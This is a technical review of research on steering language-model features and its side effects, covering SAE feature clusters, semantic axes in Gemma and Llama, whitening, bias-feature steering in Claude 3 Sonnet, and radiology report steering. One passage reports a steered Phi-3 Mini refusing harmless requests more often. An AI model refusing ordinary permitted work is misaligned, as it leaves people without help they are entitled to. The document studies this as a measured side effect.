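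One cluster of features in Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central feature is active in every case, and others respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of". On "most of" and "many of", the "some of" and "all of" features are active together, and their relative strength represents an amount that neither represents alone. The phrase is closer in meaning to "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and to "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger.

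In GPT-2 Small, a cluster of features for the word "how" seems to reflect uncertainty about its meaning. One feature dominates in "How did you guys meet?" and another in "how difficult this issue is". In a fragment such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, several are active at once. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such mixtures could reveal when a model is uncertain between two readings. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether changing the balance of features changes how the model continues the text.

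Two features can be in the same cluster without firing together. Another cluster in GPT-2 Small has seven features for the days of the week, whose activations form a ring in the right order, and an eighth that marks day names with no space in front of them. Each of the seven fires only on its own day. They are in one cluster because each fires on some of the same tokens as the eighth feature, which connects the Monday feature to the Tuesday feature indirectly.

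### Why close features may avoid each other

An SAE has to explain each token with few active features, and two near-duplicates are a poor use of that allowance. Take an SAE that may keep only a fixed number of features active. Suppose an activation contains the direction of feature i and, on top of it, the direction of feature j at strength 3. If the SAE uses only feature i, as strongly as fits best, the squared error it leaves is

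3² × (1 − cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ))

because only the part of dⱼ perpendicular to dᵢ remains unexplained. With perpendicular directions, activating feature j would remove an error of 9. At a cosine of 0.95 it would remove only about 0.9, so the SAE would usually do better to activate something else.

The penalty on total activity that Templeton and colleagues used works less directly. Two exact duplicates that are each active at 1 incur the same penalty as one feature active at 2, so this penalty doesn't by itself stop duplicates from firing together. It does favor using a single feature for things that often occur together. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a small SAE with one feature for "red" and one for "circle", where a larger SAE could have room for a "red circle" feature.

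If "red" and "circle" have perpendicular directions and a red circle activates each at 1, the penalty is 2. A dedicated "red circle" feature along their sum would reduce it to √2, or about 1.41. Its direction has a cosine of 0.71 with that of "red", but it would replace "red" on the tokens where both would otherwise fire. In a document about coloured shapes, "red" and "red circle" would then fire on different tokens within the same block. They would be close in direction and strongly associated when co-occurrence is counted by block, but not when it is counted by token.

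Some of the evidence from Clarke and colleagues fits this account. Features fired on the same token less often in larger SAEs, which have room for more dedicated features. Many pairs also fired together less often than chance would predict, but so would a code feature and a poetry feature, which nobody would expect to be close.

Their most relevant example is a cluster in Gemma-2-2b for the number words from "two" to "ten". To find out why "one" was missing, they trained a linear probe to recognise number words and looked for features with directions similar to the probe's. The feature for "one" was the most similar, but it rarely fired on the same tokens as the others. The months in GPT-2 Small have a similar gap, because the feature for May belongs to no cluster. These cases show that features with related meanings don't always fire together. They are weaker evidence about pairs of features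 with similar directions, because two features can both be similar to the probe without being as similar to each other.

A direct test would be difficult because, for rare features, phi can hardly distinguish features that never fire on the same token from features that fire independently. Suppose features for Monday and Tuesday each fire in 50 of 1,000 blocks, on one token per block. They have 40 of those blocks in common but never fire on the same token. Phi is 0.79 when computed over blocks and −0.0002 when computed over all 256,000 tokens. The second value is close to zero because the features are so rare that, even if they fired independently, they would be expected to share only about 0.01 tokens.

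Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, changed the directions and observed the effect on firing. While training an SAE with 20,480 features on GPT-2 large, Levinson penalised it for decoder directions that a much smaller SAE could rebuild from shared parts. Without the penalty, the average absolute value of phi on single tokens was about 0.0023, so the typical pair of features was almost unrelated. The best setting lowered this average by 7.5 per cent, but the strongest penalty raised it by about 3 per cent. Levinson attributes the rise to forcing directions apart even where their overlap reflected something real in the data.

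The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Four other SAEs that Levinson trained without the penalty averaged about 0.00215, and the best setting is only about 2 per cent lower. The score also ignores the sign, so it can't be used to tell whether features stopped firing together or stopped avoiding each other. The experiment suggests that features' directions are connected to whether they fire on the same tokens, but it doesn't establish whether pairs with close directions tend to fire together or avoid each other.

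### A yellow shovel

Counts over many documents show which features tend to appear together. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, asked how stable the set of active features is when the text hardly changes. If each active feature stood for one property, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" should add features for "yellow" and keep all the features for "shovel", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

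SAEs largely behaved this way on artificial data. Bolik and colleagues built activation vectors from known directions and trained SAEs on them. They then compared the set of SAE latents active for two combined features with the union of the sets active for each feature alone. When the SAE was wide enough, the match was usually above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Real models gave a very different result. The team wrote 200 series of phrases, each starting with a bare noun, as in "This is a shovel", and adding up to five adjectives. They compared only the features active on the noun, not those on the adjectives. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's original features. The loss grew with each series' number of adjectives, though the first usually caused the largest drop, and it was often greater in later layers. The pattern held broadly across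 Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

Part of this loss is unavoidable in SAEs that always keep the same number of features active, because every new feature must displace another. But the Gemma SAEs have no fixed number, and they lost features too.

Interference could explain why some of the noun's features switch off, if the adjective's direction lowers their readings. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of SAE directions to the noun's activation. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, the mixtures switched off a similar share of features to real adjectives. But the losses didn't grow with depth as they did with real adjectives, so interference is probably only a contributing cause.

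Another possible explanation is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one. It resembles the "red circle" example, with a feature for coloured tools replacing the one for tools. The Gemma SAEs use a training method designed to reduce absorption, yet their losses looked similar to those of other SAEs. Bolik and colleagues conclude that absorption is an incomplete explanation. However, the other SAEs belonged to other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

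Many of the lost features had been active earlier in the network. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, roughly 60 per cent of them had been. At the noun, about 80 per cent of these had an input near zero, so they had faded without the new context pushing them strongly negative, but in Mistral-7B nearly all had negative inputs. The count also treats a barely active feature that slipped below its threshold the same as the loss of a strong one. Li and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues both set minimum activations that would have excluded some faint features. So a loss of 50 per cent of the features needn't mean a loss of half the information.

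Bolik and colleagues describe the result as a mismatch with human judgements of how much a concept has changed. But they didn't ask people to rate the change for the adjectives, and relied instead on the intuition that a shovel stays a shovel. In a separate test, they did use human data, from classic psychology studies of categories such as birds. They grouped words by how many active features the words shared, then compared the groups with the human categories. In the smallest Gemma model, the best agreement was 0.46, compared with 0.47 for groups based on the raw activations. Shared features did slightly better in some larger Gemma models, so neither method had a consistent advantage. Neither could predict which members of a category people consider typical, such as a robin rather than a penguin.

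Sets of active features are still informative about broad topics. When the team compared 30,000 snippets from The Pile, those that shared many active features often had a recognisable subject, such as political conferences or algebra exercises. Like the lobes described by Li and colleagues, these groups are convincing as topics. Problems arise with finer distinctions, such as that between a shovel and a yellow shovel.

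It is therefore risky to assume that all the features in a cluster switch on and off together. A feature has the same neighbours in every prompt, because the decoder directions stay fixed after training, but a single adjective can change which neighbours are active. Steering activates a neighbour more easily when the text has already brought it close to its threshold, so the same clamp on the bridge feature could activate the Alcatraz feature in one prompt and no neighbours in the next, even though the overlap between the two directions is the same.

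## Steering one meaning of a word in Gemma 3 and measuring the others

Measuring how far steering one concept moves others requires steering many concepts one at a time and recording the effect on all the rest, because counting which features fire together can't show the size of these effects. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) did this for 28 scales of meaning, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 models, steered the vectors of single words, and compared the models with people who had rated the same words.

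The scales come from the semantic differential, a psychological method from the 1950s in which people rate words on scales between two opposites. The ratings are strongly correlated. For example, people tend to rate things they call soft as kind too. In many countries, three underlying dimensions account for much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Kozlowski and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model's vectors have a similar structure, and whether that structure causes steering a word on one scale to shift it on others.

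### An axis from ten pairs of opposites

The team used the embedding matrix, a table that holds one fixed vector for each token and supplies the starting vector of the residual stream. A word has the same vector there whatever text surrounds it. To build the kind–cruel axis, they took ten pairs of opposites with roughly that meaning and averaged the differences between their vectors:

d = (1/10) Σⱼ (aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻) / ‖aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻‖

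Here aⱼ⁺ is the vector of one word in pair j, such as "kind", and aⱼ⁻ is the vector of its opposite. Dividing by the length gives every pair the same weight. Averaging keeps what all ten pairs share and tends to remove anything specific to one pair, such as a second sense of one of the words.

The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 of the survey's 360 words because the models split them into several tokens, leaving 301. They also dropped 12 of the 40 scales because they nearly duplicated others, their ratings varied too much, or there were too few pairs of opposites.

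A word's position on an axis is the cosine between its vector and the axis. These positions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale, so the axes capture part of what people mean by the words.

Many pairs of axes in Gemma 3 12B are almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but many others have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, which random directions would almost never reach. Two axes also tended to have a higher cosine when people's ratings on the corresponding scales were more strongly correlated. Across pairs of scales, the correlation between these two measures was 0.76.

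As a second comparison, the team correlated the words' positions on each pair of axes. The pattern of correlations matched the survey at 0.82 for the 301 words and at 0.73 for the model's whole vocabulary, so the match doesn't depend on which words the psychologists chose.

Principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of scales that capture most of the variation, gave similar results. The first three components accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variance in the words' positions, compared with about 11 per cent if the 28 scales were uncorrelated. The first component was clearly evaluation. The second ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", which is closer to vibrancy than to potency, and the third was roughly activity. This analysis is weaker evidence about the axes than the cosines, because words can have correlated positions even on perpendicular axes if the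 vocabulary is spread unevenly through the space.

### Pushing "winter" towards beautiful

To find out how a model judges a word, Kozlowski and colleagues asked which of two opposites it associated with the word, and supplied the beginning of the answer. For "winter", the answer would begin "Between kind or cruel, I think winter is more". They then took the model's probabilities for the two possible next words and rescaled them to add up to 1:

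p = P(kind) / (P(kind) + P(cruel))

They repeated this with all ten pairs of opposites for the scale, in both orders, and averaged the results.

Then they changed the word's vector w. They added the unit-length axis d̂ for beautiful–ugly, scaled to 0.35 times the length of w, and shrank or stretched the result back to the original length:

w′ = ‖w‖ (w + 0.35 ‖w‖ d̂) / ‖w + 0.35 ‖w‖ d̂‖

In preliminary tests, a push of this size left the model coherent and the word's basic meaning intact. When asked about "winter" again, the model was more inclined to call it "kind", although the push was only towards "beautiful".

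Suppose "winter" starts out perpendicular to both axes and the axes have a cosine of 0.3. The push makes the vector √(1 + 0.35²), or about 1.06, times as long. After rescaling, its cosine with beautiful–ugly is 0.35 / 1.06, or 0.33, and its cosine with kind–cruel is 0.3 × 0.35 / 1.06, or 0.10. So before any layer runs, the word has already moved 0.3 times as far towards kind as towards beautiful. Rescaling restores the vector's original length, which shrinks everything else in the word's meaning by about 6 per cent.

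This overlap affects the answer only if later layers use it. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so attention has to carry the change from the word "winter" to that token.

Kozlowski and colleagues steered the words along each axis in both directions and measured the change on the others. The words shifted on the other axes too, and this spillover grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects were smaller in the 12B and 27B models but showed the same trend. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in sizes up to 72 billion parameters, also showed the trend, though the relationships were moderately weaker.

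This experiment is much better evidence of a link between closeness and spillover than the Golden Gate Claude transcripts, because it covers hundreds of pairs and includes a baseline without steering. Text the model had already generated under steering also can't have affected the results, because the team measured only the next token.

However, because the cosines follow human associations so closely, the result doesn't distinguish direct overlap from inference in later layers. Steering with the kind–cruel part removed from the beautiful–ugly axis would help to tell them apart, but neither this study nor its 2026 successor reports that test.

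The axes may also include a general difference between good and bad. "Beautiful" is good and "ugly" is bad, as with "kind" and "cruel", and averaging ten such pairs keeps this shared difference. If a common good–bad direction made up 30 per cent of the squared length of each axis, and the remaining parts were perpendicular, the cosine between the axes would be 0.3. Steering "winter" towards beautiful would then also move it towards good, which would favour the answer "kind" over "cruel". This is plausible because evaluation is prominent in the principal components. One could test it by removing the good–bad axis from all the others and checking whether the remaining overlaps still predict spillover.

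### The same test in the middle layers

Most steering, including in Golden Gate Claude, changes the middle layers of a network, where a word's vector already contains some information about its context. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment in the middle layers with 360 words and 32 scales. They mainly used Llama 3.2 3B, steered at layer 8, and Llama 3.1 70B, steered at layer 40.

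A word has no single fixed vector at these depths. They therefore ran each word through four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the residual stream over all the tokens and then over the prompts. They treated the opposites in the same way and again averaged the differences of ten pairs to get each axis. To steer, they used

w′ = w + 0.33 ‖w‖ d̂

and this time did not rescale the result.

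They steered only the tokens of the word being rated, which appears twice in the prompt, and measured the effect at the end of the prompt. Steering the last token might have just made "beautiful" and similar words more likely to come next, whatever the question was. Steering only a word such as "piano" could affect the answer only if later layers used the changed representation of that word. In their example, pushing "piano" towards beautiful makes the model likely to describe a piano as soft. The embedding experiment also changed only the rated word, so it has the same safeguard.

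The words' positions again correlated with human ratings, at values from a little over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Three components explained over 70 per cent of the variance in those positions. Kozlowski and Boutyline also analysed the axis vectors themselves, which avoids the problem of an unevenly spread vocabulary. Three components explained more than 45 per cent of the variance in these vectors in the 3B model and more than 33 per cent in the 70B model, compared with about 9 per cent if the axes were perpendicular. As a group, the three components span a similar space to the survey's components, but individually only the first, evaluation, closely matches its human counterpart.

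Both the direction and the size of the spillover followed the cosine. Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but steering also moved the target scale about ten times less in that model. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general, which seems right, so the smaller spillover may not mean that larger models keep meanings further apart. Measuring spillover as a share of the effect on the target would give a fairer comparison. Being harder to steer may also explain the weaker spillover in the larger Gemma 3 models, because the earlier study compared only the effects on other scales.

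Measuring spillover in percentage points can also be misleading. In Qwen3 1.7B, an Alibaba model that Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested, many pairs of axes seemed to have almost no spillover because the model was already nearly certain of many answers, so the probability had little room to move. Log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p, don't have this limit. A rise of 0.5 in the log-odds takes a probability from 50 to 62 per cent, but from 99 to only 99.4 per cent. When the team measured effects in log-odds, the cluster of pairs near zero disappeared.

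### Whether to remove the overlap

If spillover follows overlap, the obvious remedy is to remove the overlap. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had already proposed a way to do this. Their argument starts from the last step of a language model, which computes the probability of each next word y after a text x:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

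The vector λ(x) is the final state of the residual stream, and γ(y) is the output vector that the model stores for the word y. Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A, and every λ(x) by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves their dot products unchanged. The model then makes exactly the same predictions, but the angles between its vectors may be quite different. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the second coordinate of the output vectors tenfold turns these directions into (1, 0) and (1, 10), with a cosine of 0.10, and shrinking the second coordinate of λ(x) tenfold keeps the dot products the same.

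Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied a compensated change of coordinates to small image classifiers. Every prediction stayed the same, but on average between one and two of each picture's ten nearest neighbours changed. Training rewards only correct predictions, so Park and colleagues see no reason why ordinary cosines between output vectors should reflect meaning.

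They therefore choose a different measure of angle, based on what they call causally separable concepts. Two concepts are separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, since a word can't undergo both. Park and colleagues require separable concepts to be perpendicular, and they call an inner product with this property a causal inner product. Their version of it is

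⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This amounts to multiplying every vector by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and then taking the ordinary inner product. The multiplication is known as whitening, because afterwards the vocabulary varies equally in all directions.

The formula assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly drawn word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. A family of inner products satisfies this assumption, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest without a principled reason to prefer it over the others.

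The same matrix gives a steering vector. To steer a concept with direction u, one adds a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹u to λ(x). This changes the log-odds between two words that differ in a concept v in proportion to

(Cov(γ)⁻¹u) · v = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

which is zero for separable concepts. So if the assumption holds, steering at the last step has no spillover onto them.

Park and colleagues tested this on Meta's LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular after whitening, though related ones, such as different verb endings, still overlapped. In prompts like "Long live the", steering from male to female made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "King" and "king". Ordinary cosines also worked fairly well in this model. One exception was the direction from common to rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts until the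 team whitened the space. In Gemma-2B, ordinary cosines didn't capture the relations between concepts at all, while the whitened ones did. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives further evidence for whitening, since an SAE trained on unwhitened output vectors produced no meaningful features.

When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the space before building their axes, the average correlation between the words' positions and the human ratings fell by about 20 per cent, for example from 0.50 to 0.40. They argue that some of the overlap carries meaning. People judge kindness partly by a general sense of good and bad, so a space that separates the two describes their judgements less well. They also cite Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who argued in 1986 that overlap between related concepts allows a network to generalise from one to another.

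The two findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Park and colleagues checked whether steering gender leaves capitalisation unchanged, and Kozlowski and colleagues checked whether a word's position agrees with human ratings. A whitened axis could predict ratings less well and still steer with less spillover. Testing this would require steering the same 28 scales with whitened axes and comparing the spillover, which Kozlowski and colleagues don't report doing. Park and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't extend to Kozlowski and colleagues' experiment, because it covers a change to the final vector, while a change to an embedding passes through every layer before it affects the answer. Park and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work.

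The formula assumes that concepts are separable, and concepts like beauty and kindness may not be. A person can be beautiful and cruel, but it is hard to find four words that differ only in beauty and kindness, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" differ only in gender and language. If evaluative scales are correlated across the whole vocabulary, as the results from Gemma 3 suggest, the assumption fails for them. Removing overlap is much easier to defend for gender and capitalisation than for beauty and kindness.

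*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, questions what perpendicular directions in a whitened space can show. After whitening, words for joy were spread around zero on an axis for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Arbitrary categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave similar results, as did a model with random, untrained output vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening brings them even closer to perpendicular. This also limits steering, because if joy and sadness are perpendicular, steering away from joy no longer steers towards sadness.

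The objection weakens the claim that whitening reveals how a model organises its concepts. It is less of a problem for using whitening to steer, since in LLaMA-2 the method removed real overlaps, such as those with word frequency. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, suggest treating the disagreement as one about which inner product to use, because "perpendicular" is defined only relative to an inner product.

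Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a related correction in the middle layers of three models, including Gemma 3 12B. They started from the difference Δμ between a model's average activations on two kinds of text, such as true and false answers, and adjusted it for the variation within each kind:

w ∝ (Σ + cI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ is the covariance within the two kinds of text, and I is the identity matrix. A small c applies nearly the full correction, and a very large c leaves Δμ unchanged. To compare directions fairly, they chose steering strengths so that each direction changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the uncorrected difference than the best direction for detecting the concept. A partial correction steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more strongly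 than no correction, but this gain shrank or vanished when they used the same texts for detecting and steering.

This suggests that a full correction can go too far for steering. It doesn't settle the dispute about whitening, because Σ describes variation among texts of one kind, not across the vocabulary. Sadeghi and Becker also measured side effects by how much the model's predictions were disturbed overall, so a direction could do well on their test and still affect a closely related concept.

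### Axes built from opposites are not SAE features

Both semantic-axis studies obtain their steering directions differently from SAE features. Kozlowski and colleagues chose the concepts in advance and built one axis for each pair of opposites, so steering towards beautiful always steers away from ugly too. An SAE learns its features without a list of concepts. Their activations are never negative, and the SAE may have separate features for beauty and ugliness, or several for different kinds of beauty.

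SAE features and differences between average activations give different directions even when they target the same behaviour. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compared the two for instructions such as writing in capitals or in JSON, a data format. The cosines between matching directions were only about 0.44 to 0.50. Most of the selected SAE features were close to perpendicular to one another, whereas many of the semantic axes overlap. Spillover may therefore not be proportional to cosine for SAE features, and researchers have tested forecasts of their side effects separately.

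## Side effects measured when steering social-bias and radiology features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports an early set of spillover measurements for SAE features. It followed up the Golden Gate Bridge work on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The team wanted to know whether steering could make a model less biased, and whether the texts that activate a feature reliably predict the effects of steering it.

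### Gender, age, abortion and immigration

Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested 29 features, all listed in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*. Most concern gender, age, discrimination or politics, but some represent neutrality or agreement, and one represents Asian food. They added each feature's direction at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and ran the same tests at each strength. They used MMLU and PubMedQA to measure the model's knowledge, and BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, to score each of nine kinds of social bias. They used other multiple-choice questions to measure the model's views on abortion and immigration.

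Accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed fairly stable for all 29 features at steering factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum activation, which is well outside that range if the two scales are the same.

Anthropic looked for changes in bias only at steering factors between −5 and 5. The table shows the main changes from one end of that range to the other. Changes in the political answers are in percentage points.

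| Feature steered | Change on its own topic | Change on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | gender bias +10% | age bias +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | anti-abortion answers +50 | anti-immigration answers +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | anti-immigration answers +3.9 | |
| Left-wing ideologies | | anti-abortion −47, anti-immigration about −25 |
| Political neutrality | | anti-abortion +18, anti-immigration +24 |
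| Discrimination awareness | | anti-immigration −25 |

The left-wing feature had the effect its label suggests. More surprisingly, the gender feature raised age bias slightly more than gender bias, and the pro-life feature moved answers on immigration over five times as far as the immigration feature did. As far as Anthropic could tell, the pro-life feature doesn't activate on texts about immigration. If so, steering it affected immigration answers even though the two features don't activate together. Anthropic doesn't compare the features' directions, so they may or may not be close.

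The immigration feature is a poor measure, though, because its full description covers only one argument about immigration, that immigrants or foreigners take jobs from native workers. It may also activate just as readily on texts that reject this argument.

The link between gender and age may come more from the design of BBQ than from either concept. In many BBQ questions, the text doesn't reveal which of two people did something, and the correct answer is that one can't tell. Anything that makes a model more likely to pick a person could therefore raise several bias scores at once. Consistent with this, strengthening a feature for neutrality or one for multiple perspectives tended to lower all nine bias scores. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5, for example, cut age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent. The neutrality feature also slightly lowered accuracy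 on BBQ, as one would expect if the model sometimes declined to choose even when the text gave the answer.

There is evidence that the model links opinions on abortion and immigration even without steering. Durmus and colleagues compared a prompt telling the model that it generally supported abortion rights with one telling it that it generally opposed abortion. Anti-abortion answers rose from 12.8 per cent with the first prompt to 83 per cent with the second, and anti-immigration answers rose from 16.3 to about 51 per cent. The change on immigration was about half as large as the change on abortion, compared with a little over two-fifths under steering. Presumably the model has learned from its training text that people who hold one opinion often hold the other. This could also explain the spillover under steering, even if the feature directions don't overlap. However, the effects of prompting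 were erratic, as an instruction to support abortion rights strongly produced about 41 per cent anti-immigration answers, far more than the 16.3 per cent from the milder version.

These cases also come from a search of 319 combinations of 29 features with 11 kinds of bias or opinion, and the post discusses the ones that stood out. The team drew only ten samples for each question and warns that the results are noisy. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, later used BBQ to make a separate steering vector for each of eight kinds of bias. Steering with each vector in turn and scoring all eight biases would give a complete table of cross-effects to compare with the cosines.

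### A related concept or a worse model

If steering changes the score on an untargeted test, it may have affected a related concept or made the model worse in general. Goyal and Daumé therefore measure separately whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities and whether it preserves behaviours related to the target. *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls the spread from one safety behaviour to others "entanglement". The rise in age bias in Claude 3 Sonnet is unlikely to be due to general damage, because it appeared at steering strengths that left the model's knowledge largely intact.

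*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports both kinds of effect from strengthening a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model refused harmless requests more often, which is closely related to the target behavior. It also scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question in those tests, so refusals can't account for the lower scores.

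Both effects can also occur in a single answer. Durmus and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several versions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the gender feature steered at 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it didn't complete the sentence and instead talked about women in elementary teaching.

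Tests on unrelated concepts may find few side effects. *SAE++* (2026), a study of steered image captions, used a judge model to check for 20 concepts unrelated to the target. Steering changed whether the judge marked a concept as present in at most 0.5 per cent of cases on average. But these concepts were rare in the captions even without steering, so steering could have made one several times more or less likely without changing this figure much. The check also left out related concepts, where spillover is most likely.

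### Pleural effusions and pacemakers

Chest X-ray reports are well suited to studying side effects because they are short and consist mostly of separate findings. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, steered MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes such reports from X-ray images and patient information. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the model's middle layer. For almost half of these features, the automatic labels were no better than chance at predicting when the feature would fire. They chose 67 features with much better labels, favouring frequent ones because early tests suggested these were easier to steer. The results are therefore meant to be close to a best case.

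For each feature, the radiology researchers added its decoder direction at strength 10 to the activations at every token and generated reports for 7,906 X-ray studies. If the decoder vectors have length one, as is usual, the added vector was about 45 per cent as long as a typical activation vector. That is close to the relative strength at which Louapre's Llama model began to generate text about the Eiffel Tower.

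GPT-4o then compared each steered report with the unsteered one and gave two scores from 0 to 1. The on-target score measured how much better the steered report represented the feature's concept, and the off-target score measured how much the rest of the report had changed. Any score above 0.1 counted as a change.

Overall, steering produced more off-target than on-target changes. Across all features, about 35 per cent of cases showed neither. The feature for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, produced both kinds in 27.4 per cent of cases. Purely on-target changes were much rarer. The feature for clear lungs produced them most often, in 11.3 per cent of cases. The features for rib fractures, scoliosis and urgent telephone calls about findings did worst, each causing off-target changes in more than half of the reports and almost no on-target ones.

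Bouzid and colleagues judge that most of the off-target changes did not result from clinical relationships between findings, though they didn't count them. One exception came from steering the pleural effusion feature. The original report described a patchy area at the base of the left lung as a possible infection and ruled out an effusion. The steered report added a small effusion and described the patchy area as possible atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue that often accompanies an effusion.

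In some of the other published examples, the side effects may be more closely related to the target than their scores suggest. Steering a pacemaker feature added a pacemaker to one report, but it also moved the end of a feeding tube from the stomach to the right atrium of the heart, where one wire of a dual-lead pacemaker normally ends but a feeding tube never should. In another report, steering the telephone feature added a small pneumothorax, or partly collapsed lung. Bouzid and colleagues count this as unrelated to the feature's label, but a radiologist would phone a colleague about a new pneumothorax, so the feature may stand for urgent findings in general. By contrast, steering the scoliosis feature added calcified lymph nodes and surgical wires to a report, which have no obvious connection with a curved spine.

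The off-target score also counts changes that have little to do with any concept. In one of the worked examples that Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o, omitting a statement that the lungs showed no focal consolidation scored 0.2, twice the cut-off. When the original report was vague, such as "No significant interval change", a more detailed steered report could score high however it differed. The instructions were also confusing because they asked how far the rest of the report had stayed unchanged but defined 1 as a strong change, so GPT-4o had to infer the direction of the scale from the examples.

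The side effects can't all be noise, because features that caused more off-target change when strengthened also tended to cause more when weakened, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the change any push would cause. Radiologists could then sort the off-target changes by their relation to the target to find out how much of the rest is spillover onto related findings.

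### Why related words can rise first

Bouzid and colleagues used a single strength for all 67 features, but the choice of strength affects which side effects appear. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how the probability of each possible next word changes as the strength increases. They consider steering vectors made from differences of average activations, and assume a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In such a model, steering at strength a changes the probability p(z) of a word z to

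pₐ(z) = p(z) e^(a M(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(a M(z′)), with the sum over all words z′

Here M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the word z is after texts that express the concept than after texts that don't. As steering gets stronger, a word becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average for the words the model would currently write. But stronger steering also raises that average, because it makes words with a high M more likely. A word with a middling M therefore becomes more likely at first and then less likely. Only the words with the highest M keep becoming more likely.

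Suppose someone steers towards "evil". Ordinary words have an M of 0 and start with 90 per cent of the probability. Loosely related words such as "cold" have an M of 1 and start with 9 per cent, and words such as "murderous" have an M of 2 and start with 1 per cent.

| Strength | Ordinary words | "Cold" and similar | "Murderous" and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
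| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

At strength 1, the loosely related words have gained about 11 percentage points and the evil words only about 5. The loosely related words start with an advantage because they are more common in ordinary text. At strength 4, the target words have largely replaced them. The theory divides the vocabulary into concepts that share no words, so it doesn't cover words that are only partly about evil, but the formula works the same way for them.

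Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters, and mostly found the same rise and fall. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", a larger Gemma model judged whether the texts expressed the concept. The share it judged to do so rose early, dipped and then rose again, although the theory predicts a steady increase. The early rise came from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as successes because its instructions allowed any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense.

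The team then wrote stricter instructions, with examples of sorrow, darkness and winter that should not count as evil, and most of the early rise disappeared. A lenient judge can therefore count spillover as success, which makes weak steering look more effective than it is. A strict judge can make the opposite mistake, as when Louapre's grading model gave no credit for mentioning Paris. Louapre's steered model also gave business ideas a French flavour at a lower strength than it took to bring up the tower, which fits the pattern in the table.

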